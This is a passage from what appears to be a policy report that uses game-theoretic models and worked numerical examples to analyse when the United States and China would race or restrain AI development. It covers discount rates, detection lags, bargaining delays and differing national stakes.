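| Payoff compared with mutual restraint | No discounting | 3% | 7% |
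|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | −8 | +5.6 | +20.2 |
| Both race | −20 | −6.4 | +8.2 |
| It holds back alone | −32 | −18.4 | −3.8 |
| Situation | Coordination game | Prisoner's dilemma | No shared interest in restraint |

At 7%, both states now prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint. Game theorists call this a deadlock. Enforcement cannot help, because neither state wants the agreement. The 3% column also changes, from a coordination game to a prisoner's dilemma.

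A higher discount rate now weakens the case for restraint in two ways, because it reduces the weight given to the later catastrophe and increases the loss from waiting for AI's benefits. The overall value of AI also matters now, whereas in the original model only A − B did. With these numbers, both states still share an interest in restraint at a 3% discount rate if it delays AGI by less than about five and a half years. At 7%, the delay must be shorter than about nineteen months. A short, well-timed slowdown can therefore be in both states' interest when a long one is not.

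### Returns before AGI arrives

Abraham and colleagues also present a second version of their model, which includes the returns states earn from AI before AGI arrives. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and each state then collects a return. The expected number of such rounds, here called n, is p / (1 − p), so n is one when p is 0.5 and nine when p is 0.9.

In the simpler form of this version, each state picks one strategy and keeps to it until AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is stable if

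temptation − catastrophe cost < n × (return from joint restraint − return from racing alone)

Abraham and colleagues conclude that restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely in any given round, because the returns before AGI then matter more. They list a higher return from restraint as a separate condition that helps, but their first conclusion depends on it. A distant AGI magnifies any difference between the returns from restraint and from racing, so if racing has the higher return in the meantime, a distant AGI strengthens the incentive to race.

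In the example with a ten-year delay at 3%, racing alone leaves a state 2.9 worse off. Suppose that each round also brings a state 3 if both hold back and 4 if it races alone. If AGI has an even chance of arriving in each round, racing brings an expected extra return of 1, and restraint is still stable. If the chance is only 10%, the expected extra return is 9. With AGI this distant, the state gains 6.1 by racing, and the coordination game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

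If the two returns are swapped, so that restraint brings the better return each round, a longer delay makes restraint more worthwhile. At 7%, a state that would otherwise gain 1.8 by racing alone ends up 7.2 worse off, because it gives up nine rounds of better returns from restraint. Discounting from one round to the next does not change the condition, because in every round a state receives either the AGI payoff or that round's return, and both shrink together.

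The short-lived premiums that companies earn on the best models suggest that racing earns more than restraint in the years before AGI. Abraham and colleagues note that this could reverse if hasty development causes small accidents and the public reaction stalls progress. Racing also ties up money and chips that could earn a return elsewhere. But if a state expects to sell the best models every year, a long wait for AGI gives it no reason to find restraint easier.

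Restraint is easier to sustain if each state can watch the other and respond. Under what game theorists call a grim trigger, both hold back until one of them races, and then both race for good. Abraham and colleagues' condition for this to work amounts to

catastrophe cost + n × (return from joint restraint − return from joint racing) > (1 − p) × temptation + p × (return from racing alone − return from joint racing)

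The left side is what a state loses when restraint collapses, and the right side is what it gains from one round of racing alone. Suppose joint racing returns 2 a round, the other returns are 3 and 4 as before, and p is 0.9. With a ten-year delay at 7%, the left side is 19.2 and the right side is 3.0. Restraint holds easily, although it would fail with the same returns if each state had to commit to one strategy.

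The result changes if joint racing yields higher returns than joint restraint. With returns of 3 for joint restraint, 4 for joint racing and 5 for racing alone, the left side at 7% is 1.2 and the right side is 2.1, so restraint fails. At 3%, the left side is 5.9 and restraint holds. But if the states expect to wait more than about fifteen rounds for AGI, the extra returns from joint racing outweigh the loss from catastrophe even at 3%, and the states no longer share an interest in restraint. Repeated play alone therefore does not solve the problem. In Root's model of the United States and China, adding repeated play made the competition worse, although risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

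In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave when racing brings immediate gains and later danger. The 338 participants played a race in pairs, choosing Safe or Unsafe development in each round. Unsafe development moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback at the end for a player who won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

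Players chose Unsafe about as often when the risk could reach 90% as when it could reach 60%, and their measured attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. They chose Unsafe more often if the other player had just done so. They also tended to choose it more often when they were behind. The researchers looked for these last two patterns only after finding nothing in their planned comparisons, so the patterns need confirming. The setback was also private, so neither player could ruin the other. Still, the results give reason to doubt that real decision-makers would respond to the size of a later loss as smoothly as the formulas imply.

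### Superintelligence and its perceived cost

Abraham and colleagues treat the two states as equals, whereas Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let one of them lead. They model a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all economically relevant fields. A state gains 1 from a safe win and loses a multiple of that if it loses control of the AI. The multiple depends on how bad the state believes losing control would be. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control, and pausing removes that risk for a state that wins.

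The model has four possible outcomes. In "Safe Harmony", the perceived harm from racing is so great that each state pauses whatever the other does. In "Trust", each pauses if it expects the other to, which makes this a coordination game. In "Preemption", both race. In "Subversion", the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking.

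Their formulas show that when two equally advanced states are in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, a mutual pause is stable if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A state would pause even against a racing rival if losing control is at least 8.9 times as bad as winning is good. If one state has a lead so large that it would win 95% of the time when both made the same choice, that state pauses no matter how small or large the harm from losing control. The laggard races unless losing control is more than 3.9 times as bad as winning is good.

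A smaller prize makes restraint much easier. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning instead of nothing, the cost needed for a stable mutual pause between equally matched states falls from 1.6 to 0.8. More uncertainty about whether a sprint would succeed has a similar effect.

The model has no dates, but an analyst can discount the perceived cost in the same way as c. Suppose that equally advanced states think losing control is ten times as bad as winning is good. With no delay, they are in Safe Harmony. If the loss comes ten years later, the perceived cost falls to 7.4 at a 3% discount rate and 5.1 at 7%, and they are in Trust at both rates. They reach Preemption only if the delay exceeds 62 years at 3% or 27 years at 7%. If they instead think losing control is only twice as bad as winning is good, they reach Preemption after about eight years at 3% or three and a half at 7%. These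 figures overstate the case for restraint because the model treats the winner's prize as lost when control is lost. A winner who enjoyed the prize for years first would have less reason to pause.

The 15% figure is the weakest input. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys that asked AI researchers how likely very bad outcomes are. Those surveys measure total risk, but the model treats the figure as the risk added by racing and assumes no danger if the winner has paused. If racing added only 5 percentage points, equally advanced states would need a perceived cost of 2.9 for a stable mutual pause. Even that understates the requirement, because the model also makes less risky racing slower. If racers kept the same boost in speed at the same 5 points, the required cost would be 6.8.

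Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, which would bring a moratorium closer. They cite open letters, polls in which most Americans worry about AI, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and the safety institutes that followed. These are good evidence that concern has spread since 2023, but poor evidence that governments put the cost above any particular threshold, because a government can sign a declaration and found an institute without giving up a lead. A poll that asks whether AI threatens humanity also doesn't measure when people expect the harm, and a government that expects it in thirty years may share the public's fear and still race. Roussel and colleagues also note that a four-year presidential cycle can favour policies that conflict with a country's long-term interest.

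### The argument against calling it a prisoner's dilemma

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* answers people who think no agreement could hold. One of them, Hunter Ash, argues that deterrence works for nuclear weapons because a state can build them without firing them, whereas building AGI and "firing" it are the same act. On this view, a state that holds back has no way to retaliate, so restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%.

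The essay replies with a short calculation. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If one side builds it, that side either wins or loses control and brings doom on everyone. If both race, each has an even chance of getting there first. Winning is as good as losing is bad. Mutual restraint is stable once the chance of doom exceeds

1 / (1 + how many times worse doom is than winning is good)

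If doom is as bad as winning is good, restraint is worthwhile only if the chance of doom is at least 50%. If doom is nine times as bad, 10% is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. Among the heads of leading AI companies, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of doom at 10% or more, while Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis have said only that it is not zero.

The reply's arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't account for when doom would occur. If doom is nine times as bad and comes ten years after victory, the chance of doom needed to justify restraint rises from 10% to 13% at a 3% discount rate, and to 18% at 7%. With a thirty-year delay, it rises to 21% and 46% respectively. The threshold for a government that discounts at 7% and expects thirty good years first is therefore close to Ash's figure. But with a ten-year delay, the essay's conclusion holds for anyone who shares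 Amodei's or Musk's worry and thinks doom is much more than nine times as bad.

The essay also finds that the fear of losing cannot turn a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. This appears to contradict Abraham and colleagues, in whose model a worse second place (a lower B) increases the temptation. The results differ because the two works define restraint differently. In the essay, nobody builds superintelligence under restraint, so a state cannot lose while both hold back. In Abraham and colleagues' model, somebody still builds AGI, so a state that keeps its word may come second anyway. The essay's result therefore applies to a ban but not to pacing, under which development continues and one side will eventually be first.

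Even under a ban, fear of losing makes trust harder. If the chance of doom is 15% and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a state should hold back only if its rival is more than 63% likely to do so. If losing is also twice as bad as winning is good, that threshold rises to 72%. The essay concedes that verification and assurance are the hard part, but holds that an agreement would not strictly need enforcement once each side was sure the other would comply.

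It also mentions that when the gain from winning is larger than the loss from losing, a low enough chance of doom leads to deadlock, where both sides prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint. Delay makes deadlock much more likely. Suppose losing is half as bad as winning is good, and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. With no delay, both sides prefer a mutual race if the chance of doom is below 2.7%. If doom comes thirty years later and is discounted at 7% a year, that threshold rises to 17%.

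### Racing at an expected loss

A state may race even when it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had raced. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, they put more of the industry's resources into speed. Above a critical number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but they race for it anyway. Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out would still suffer the catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

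The two-state example works the same way. When the rival races and the catastrophe comes ten years after AGI, a state that discounts at 3% gets −14.9 by racing and −26.9 by holding back. Racing is better by 12, and the difference is the same at 7% or with no discounting, because the loss from the catastrophe appears in both results and cancels out.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* relies on this cancellation, which holds however patient the states are. The paper assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will not stop, while Abraham and colleagues consider a moment when both states can still choose whether to race. Persuading a government to discount the future less can therefore encourage restraint only if that government believes its rival might hold back.

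The cancellation depends on the assumption that one racer is enough to cause the full danger, which Abraham and colleagues list among their model's limits. Suppose instead that each racer adds 2 percentage points of risk, so two racers add 4. With a ten-year delay and a 3% discount rate, a state facing a racing rival now gets −29.8 by racing and −26.9 by holding back. It should hold back whatever the rival does, and it needs neither trust nor a treaty. At 7% it gets −20.3 by racing and −22.2 by holding back, so the prisoner's dilemma returns. The danger added by a second racer is therefore as important as the discount rate, and it may differ by type of catastrophe. A second hurried project gives AI another chance to escape control, but it may add less to the risk of terrorists obtaining a weapon design, because they need only one careless developer.

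*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) studies the harsher case, in which the least careful player alone determines the risk. Each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Loosening them makes the technology stronger in the contest that follows, but it may cross an unknown line beyond which everyone is ruined. It is always an equilibrium for every player to drop all restrictions. More careful equilibria may also exist, but how careful they can be depends only on the player who values winning most relative to avoiding ruin. If a small advantage is decisive enough, everyone drops all restrictions, even if they all fear catastrophe far more than they value victory.

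A government that gives a later catastrophe half its full weight behaves as if it valued winning twice as much. If two otherwise identical states discount at 7% and 3%, the one discounting at 7% limits how much restraint both can sustain. The more patient state gains nothing from being more careful than its rival, because its extra care does not reduce the risk.

Polborn finds that competition is most dangerous with two competitors when the prize is small compared with the catastrophe, because with more players a slight loosening of safety is less likely to decide who wins. His later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda finds that more firms bring more danger. In the later model, an extra competitor draws more of a fixed pool of resources away from safety. Neither result is firm enough to establish whether a third AI power would make the race between the United States and China safer.

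Both papers identify a route to restraint that does not depend on patience. In Polborn's model, if the players move one after another instead of all at once, only the most careful equilibrium remains. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm that can credibly commit to going slower may lead its rivals to slow down too, leaving all of them better off. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race.

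The ten-year example at 7%, which is a prisoner's dilemma, shows how strong this effect has to be. Suppose the rival is 90% likely to race if the first state races. Racing then has an expected payoff of −9.0, and holding back is better if it lowers the chance that the rival races to about 40% or less. That is a demanding condition, but a state can meet it without being certain of the rival's response, which it would need to be if it looked only for guarantees. The rival must be able to see the restraint and have time to respond before AGI arrives.

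### Conclusions that survive other assumptions

In all of these examples, as long as the catastrophe comes after the gains, a longer delay or a higher discount rate never makes restraint easier. Similarly, a lower discount rate favours pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race between firms. The discount rate has no effect in only one case, where a race is certain to happen and a second racer does not increase the danger.

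The claim that rivals always share an interest in restraint is much less secure. It holds in Abraham and colleagues' basic model and follows from Roussel and colleagues' formulas, but in both, states compete for a prize that racing makes neither larger nor earlier. Anyone who relies on the claim has to show either that a mutual race would not bring AI's benefits much sooner, or that the added risk outweighs the extra years of benefits at the chosen discount rate.

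The least secure conclusion is whether states face a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. With a temptation of 12 and a catastrophe cost of 20, the answer changes if racing adds 1 percentage point of risk instead of 2, and nobody can measure that risk to within a percentage point. Analysts who classify the game should therefore report how far each input could move before the classification changed. If the temptation and the discounted catastrophe cost are close, a treaty with inspections and prompt penalties is the safer design because it would work in either game, whereas one that relies on trust would fail in a prisoner's dilemma.

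## Racing and slowing over many years: when patience helps

In a race that lasts for years, each side can watch the other and change its own speed. If the most dangerous years come last, patience often favours slowing down, because a government with a lower discount rate gives those years more weight. But in some races the discount rate makes no difference, and in others patience is a reason to race.

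Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms shows when patience helps, and they think it might also fit the United States and China. The firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Players that also cared about the wider losses, as a government presumably would, could sustain restraint more easily.

### A safety threshold that moves

Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. The safety threshold advances at a fixed speed g, less than 1, whatever the firms do. Pacing, which the heads of several American AI companies endorsed in September 2026, means moving along the threshold at speed g. There is no hazard until the more capable firm goes above the threshold.

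Until a disaster happens, each firm earns

profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

where α is larger than β, so that both firms gain when they advance together. With α = 2 and β = 1, a firm that gains one unit of capability while its rival stands still multiplies its profit by 7.4. If both gain a unit, each multiplies its profit by 2.7.

The model compares two patterns of behaviour. In the first, both firms always race. In the second, the firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may race a little further and then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level with each other and with the threshold, both pace.

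### The three regions

Suppose both firms start on the threshold. If they pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) without risk. If they race, profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but the firms face the hazard. When the hazard is smaller than that extra growth, racing is worth more than pacing. Pacing then cannot last, because either firm can secure at least the racing payoff by going at full speed, which sets the frontier and ensures that its rival is never more capable.

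The hazard cutoff is higher for a firm whose rival always races. If the firm slows to speed g, its growth falls by (1 − g)α because its rival does not slow with it. When the hazard exceeds that amount, a firm in the lead gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
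| Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and pacing are possible |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the actual hazard does, which may rise over time.

In the middle region, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other, as in a coordination game. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, permanent pacing is worth 0.400 per unit of initial profit and permanent racing is worth 0.345. But if a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gets only 0.340, because it gives up its lead for a short safe period.

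### When the discount rate drops out

If the hazard above the threshold is constant, the discount rate r has no effect on which region the firms are in. Pacing is worth 1 / (r − g(α − β)) and racing is worth 1 / (r + hazard − (α − β)). Since r enters both formulas in the same way, the comparison depends only on the hazard and the extra growth from racing. The hazard and the extra growth start as soon as the race does and last as long as it does, so impatience reduces them equally. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 at every discount rate.

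Impatience favours racing when the hazard grows as the race goes on, because the firms collect extra profit first and face most of the danger later. In the example, the hazard is 6.4124 times the distance above the threshold. It starts at zero, and the chance of disaster in a race reaches 10% after a quarter of a unit of time, 33% after half a unit and 80% after a whole one. Fudenberg and Koh set r at 3, which gives an effective hazard of 0.90. Their formula gives the other rows.

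| r | Effective hazard | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.12 | 0.667 | 0.472 | Only pacing |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Both possible |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.182 | 0.181 | Both possible |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.154 | 0.155 | Only racing |

Pacing disappears when r reaches about 6.5. At r = 7, every equilibrium that starts with the firms level on the threshold is a permanent race, even if firms can threaten to punish past behaviour.

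These values of r are discount rates over the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability, not over a year. An r of 3 would mean 3% a year only if that took a century, and profits in a joint race would then grow by just 1% a year. If they grew by 10% a year, the unit of time would be ten years, and pacing would hold up to a discount rate of about 65% a year. The model also requires r to exceed the growth rate of profits in a joint race, so it does not cover official discount rates of 3% to 7% if AI raises profits faster than that. The example therefore shows the direction in which patience works, but not the discount rate at which a real government would change its mind.

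Faster safety research can make up for impatience, because firms then give up less growth by pacing. At r = 7, pacing becomes possible again once g rises from 0.5 to about 0.8.

Patience helps less when a slowdown starts late, because the danger continues until safety catches up. If the firms are level and 0.2 units above the threshold, the chance of disaster during that time is 23%. At 0.65 units it is 93%, and even at r = 3 the firms do no better by slowing down than by racing on. A government that keeps postponing restraint can therefore wait until restraint is no longer worthwhile, even if it would have been earlier.

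### How slow detection undermines pacing

So far each firm has seen its rival's capability immediately. In practice, companies have models that they have not yet released, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm that cheats can race in secret for the whole lag. When its rival finds out and starts racing too, the cheating firm keeps its lead, because neither firm can go faster than full speed.

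In the middle region, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough, and patience matters even when the hazard is constant. An impatient firm is more tempted to cheat because the secret lead comes before the dangerous race. With a hazard of 0.7 and α, β and g as before, the longest lag at which pacing can be sustained is 0.32 if r is 2, 0.20 if r is 3, and 0.09 if r is 6. If a unit of time is ten years, these lags are about three years at a discount rate of 20% a year, two years at 30%, and eleven months at 60%. Outside evaluators who can see unreleased models would shorten the lag.

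Quick detection also has a drawback in a companion paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026). In its model, a firm that stops developing can never restart, and the danger ends when the last firm stops. A firm should then stop when the hazard exceeds the percentage by which further development would raise its profit. The discount rate doesn't affect this threshold, even though the hazard rises over time, because a firm can profit from developing now and still stop before the danger grows.

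Rivalry raises the limit on how long firms will keep going. In one of the paper's examples, the firms split a growing prize according to their relative capability. A firm whose rival never started would stop at time 1.9, when the chance of disaster has reached 44%. Two evenly matched firms can go on until 3.5, when the chance has reached 78%, even though each would see immediately if the other stopped.

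If firms take too long to learn that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster strikes can become an equilibrium, because a firm that stops first stays exposed to the danger and loses ground until its rival notices. If they learn quickly, each firm is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If the firms are also unsure whether their rival would ever stop, a moderate improvement in monitoring can destroy an equilibrium in which both stop early, and only a larger improvement restores it. If they trust each other too little, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

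### A distant prize and accumulating risks

A long race can be safer than a short one even if nobody discounts the future. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled a population of developers who race in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Each round pays a benefit of 4, and finishing first pays a prize of 10,000. Safe developers bear a cost every round. Unsafe developers avoid it and move 1.5 times as fast, but risk a setback that wipes out everything they have earned.

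If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 a round, so finishing first is almost all that matters. Two unsafe developers share the prize 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, which is better for both unless the risk of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. But safe development spreads only if the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78%. This is because a safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. Between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off developing safely, yet unsafe development takes over. Han and colleagues want regulation only in that range. They find that enforcing safety below it would make the developers worse off.

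If the race takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 a round. With a 60% risk of a setback, safe developers now win out, as do those who start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Copying does not help in the short race, because a rival that was unsafe from the first round is already ahead.

In this model, distance helps by spreading the prize over many ordinary rounds. In the RAND model, a distant AGI helps only if restraint yields more than racing in the meantime. A patient state gives a distant prize more weight, so patience can work against the effect of distance, and neither result is an argument for patience. If AI matches the best researchers within a couple of years, as some now forecast, the short race is the relevant one.

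Risks that build up over time are a better reason to expect patience to help. In Root's model of the United States and China, repeated play, powerful new weapons from AGI breakthroughs and the option of a pre-emptive strike all make the rivalry worse. Cooperation, in this case on nonproliferation, becomes possible only when Root adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems. This agrees with Fudenberg and Koh's result, because a growing danger gives patient players a reason to stop that they lack when the danger is constant, though it doesn't make cooperation likely.

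### Patience and lasting dominance

The earlier two-state examples mostly treated the benefit of racing as a one-time gain that came before the catastrophe. Lasting dominance would instead bring gains every year, including many years after a catastrophe might have happened, and a patient state gives those later years more weight.

In an invented example, racing raises a state's chance of dominance by 8 percentage points, and dominance is worth 10 a year forever, starting in year fifteen. Racing also raises the chance of a catastrophe in year twenty by 3 percentage points. The table gives present values for two kinds of catastrophe: one in which the state loses 1,000 once and then recovers, and one in which it loses 100 every year from then on.

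| Discount rate | Expected gain from dominance | Expected loss, if the state recovers | Expected loss, if it is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| 3% | 17.6 | 16.6 | 57.0 |
| 1% | 69.6 | 24.6 | 248.3 |

At a discount rate of 7%, the state prefers restraint whether or not it could recover from the catastrophe. If it could recover, it would rather race at 3%, and at 1% the gain from dominance is almost three times the loss. If the loss is permanent, a lower rate strengthens the case for restraint, because it gives more weight to whichever effect lasts longer. A government that fears extinction should therefore become more cautious as it becomes more patient, but one that fears an epidemic or a limited war may become more willing to race.

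Caring more about the future can also give a state that fears a rival's dominance more reason to strike early. During the American nuclear monopoly after 1945, some scientists argued for a preventive war because they feared long-run totalitarianism. Suppose a state expects to fall behind and lose 1 unit a year forever, starting in year fifteen, but could prevent this through sabotage today at a loss of 10 units. At a discount rate of 7%, the future losses have a present value of 5.5, so sabotage is not worthwhile, but at 3% they have a present value of 22, so it is.

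Patient rivals may also cooperate in unsafe ways. Fudenberg and Koh show that when r plus a constant hazard is less than α, and the hazard lies in the middle region, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing above the safety threshold and both do better than they would by pacing. Each firm is patient enough to wait its turn, but the arrangement exposes both to disaster.

### Patience makes bargaining harder

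Rivals have to choose an agreement before they can keep it. The United States and China could agree on many different paces of AI development and limits on chips, and each would prefer the terms that protected its own position. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998), two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt and then have to enforce it.

Patience helps with enforcement. The longest delay in detecting cheating that a given deal can survive is inversely proportional to the discount rate, so it is 2.3 times as long at 3% as at 7%. But patience makes the bargaining harder. Each state holds out in the hope that the other will give in. A patient state gains more from the better deal, because it counts more years of it, and cares less about getting a deal this year instead of next. If the states do not settle at once, then

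expected delay = (x − y) / (r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)))

where x − y is the yearly difference between the better deal and the worse one, and c₁ and c₂ are the two states' yearly costs of having no deal. As r approaches zero, the delay grows without limit.

Fearon gives an example in which getting one's preferred deal is 20% better than giving in. At a discount rate of 10%, the standoff lasts a year on average in the least efficient equilibrium, and the states have a 63% chance of settling within a year. At 7%, the average is 1.4 years and the chance is 50%. At 3%, the average is 3.3 years and the chance is 26%. The race continues during the standoff, and if it becomes more dangerous, having no deal harms both states more, which pushes them to settle. Doubling that harm for each state in the example halves the average delay at 3% to 1.7 years.

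The result is weaker if the states can propose compromises. When they can offer any split and know each other's interests, the standard theory predicts immediate agreement at every discount rate. If each is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, patience may lengthen or shorten the delay before agreement, depending on the equilibrium.

Fearon finds some support for his argument in case studies of trade and economic negotiations, where governments argued more about who would make concessions than about cheating. He notes that these cases are a biased sample because states seldom bargain seriously over a deal they do not expect to be able to enforce, so the sample leaves out the worst enforcement problems. If nobody can yet verify limits on AI, enforcement may still be the main obstacle to a deal, and more patience would help with that.

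Once states can enforce an agreement, its terms matter more. States have less reason to hold out for better terms when the gains from cooperation are temporary, so a two-year slowdown should be easier to negotiate than a permanent division of AI power. A firm deadline also helps. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions in 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority ran out.

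Lopsided deals are harder to enforce between equally powerful states, because the state with the worse terms has more reason to cheat. Stafford and Trager (2022) study a deal in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The laggard can resume racing if the leader stops sharing, which makes the leader's promise more credible than a promise of money. However, they find that when being first is very valuable, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is moderate.

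### Waiting to learn

Real options methods, which came up in connection with discount rates, give waiting a value that generally rises with uncertainty.

Suppose that a state can deploy AGI now, gaining 100 if it is safe and losing 1,000 if it is not, and that there is a 2% chance it is unsafe. Deploying now has an expected value of 98 − 20 = 78. Five more years of research would show whether the AGI is safe, and the state would then deploy it only if it was. Waiting is therefore worth 98 discounted over five years, which is 84.5 at an annual discount rate of 3% and 69.9 at 7%. Waiting is better only if the state is patient enough to have a discount rate below about 4.7%. If the chance of unsafe AGI were 5%, waiting would be better at any discount rate up to 16%.

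A rival changes this calculation. If the rival deploys first and takes the whole prize, the state that waited still faces the 2% risk and has an expected value of −20. At a 3% discount rate, waiting is better only if the state is at least 94% sure that its rival will wait too. If the rival is certain to deploy, the state faces the same expected loss from catastrophe whether or not it waits, as in the earlier two-state example, and going first is better by 98.

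*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) uses this cancellation to explain why the United States and China are accelerating when option theory seems to recommend delay. In Tan's model, a state races once the prize is large enough to make leading better than following, even if the prize is too small to justify the risk. Suppose deployment costs 10, AGI has a 90% chance of being safe, a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000 for each state, and the loser of the race gets none of the prize. States then race for any prize above 11, although deployment has a positive expected value only for prizes above 122. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region."

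The name overstates what the model shows. Neither threshold includes a discount rate or a measure of uncertainty, so Tan does not calculate the value of waiting or show that rivalry destroys it. The conclusion comes from assuming that if one state waits, the other deploys immediately and at the same risk. This assumption fits a race in its last months but fits poorly when both states can see that they are years from AGI.

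Tan accepts that reliable verification would give the leader time to put safety first while its rival is far behind. This protection weakens near the end of the race, when a state that is behind and sees its rival about to finish may rush out an unsafe system. Sharing the prize also helps. If the loser gets 40% of it, the prize has to exceed 56, rather than 11, before the states race, and if they split it equally, neither has a reason to rush.

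Tan also proposes making whoever deploys first liable for a catastrophe, but the formula for the required liability must be wrong, because it gives zero when the loser gets nothing, and the suicide region clearly exists in that case. Setting the two thresholds equal instead gives a liability as large as the whole loss from the catastrophe, which no court could collect from a great power.

A state may also want to deploy first because it thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. In Tan's model, this belief adds a gain from leading equal to the loss from catastrophe times the difference in the probability of safety. If the loss is 1,000 and a state believes its AGI is 5 percentage points more likely to be safe, the extra gain is 50. If the catastrophe would come ten years after deployment, this gain is worth 25 today at a 7% discount rate and 37 at 3%. Such a state has more reason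 to deploy first the more it cares about a later catastrophe, and its rival may also believe that its own AGI would be safer.

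## Comparing the stakes of the United States and China

Most of the examples so far used identical rivals, but the United States and China hold different places in the race, want partly different things from AI, and have leaders with different political calendars. In the table, "measured" entries come from tests or public records, "stated" entries from officials, and "assumed" entries from an analyst's judgement.

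| Input | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the race | In front (measured) | About three to eight months behind, depending on the model and the test (measured) |
| Gain sought | Leadership at the frontier (stated) | Wide use of AI across the economy (stated), and independence from American chips (assumed) |
| Leader's calendar | President Trump's last term ends in January 2029 (measured) | President Xi's term as party leader ends in 2027, with no limit on further terms (measured) |
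| Official view of catastrophic risk | The president plays it down, but federal safety work covers cybersecurity and alignment (stated) | Xi wants AI under human control, but the foreign ministry criticises "fear-mongering" (stated) |
| Exposure, if a catastrophe killed a tenth of the population | 33 million deaths, or almost twelve years of output (assumed) | 140 million deaths, or almost twelve years of output (assumed) |

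The two losses in the last row are equal in years of output because economists value a life by what people will pay to avoid a risk of dying, which rises roughly in proportion to income. The earlier estimate for the United States put a life at $10 million. Chinese income per person is a little under a sixth of the American level, so the same method puts a Chinese life at about $1.6 million. These sums measure what a country could pay for safety, and they do not mean that a Chinese life matters less.

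The gains the two governments seek differ mainly in emphasis. The US government called its July 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*. A month later, China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for adoption of intelligent devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. But China has also said since 2017 that it wants to lead the world in AI by 2030.

A state that mainly wants its factories and hospitals to use AI gives up less by slowing frontier development, because it can keep spreading the models it already has. In the standard example from Abraham and colleagues' model, coming first was worth 60 more than coming second, and the temptation to race was 12. If coming first is worth only 20 more to China, its temptation is 4. Nobody has measured how much more either country values coming first than coming second, although this can matter as much as the discount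 rate.

Each government's view of the risk is more complex than its leader's best-known remarks suggest. According to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, the Trump administration narrowed federal safety work to cybersecurity and alignment, where officials recognise that a catastrophe could undermine national security. In China, the head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, according to Castillo and Chan's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

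### The same catastrophe under two horizons

Suppose the two states differ only in how much weight their leaders give to the future. Each has a temptation of 12, and racing leads to a catastrophe ten years after AGI, with a loss of 20. One leader discounts at 3% a year and so values that loss at 14.9. The other uses the same rate but has a 10% chance of leaving office each year and doesn't care what happens afterwards. That leader has a 35% chance of still being in office when the catastrophe comes, and so values the loss at only 5.2.

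| Payoff compared with mutual restraint | Leader who counts 14.9 | Leader who counts 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Its state races alone | −2.9 | +6.8 |
| Both race | −14.9 | −5.2 |
| Its state holds back alone | −26.9 | −17.2 |

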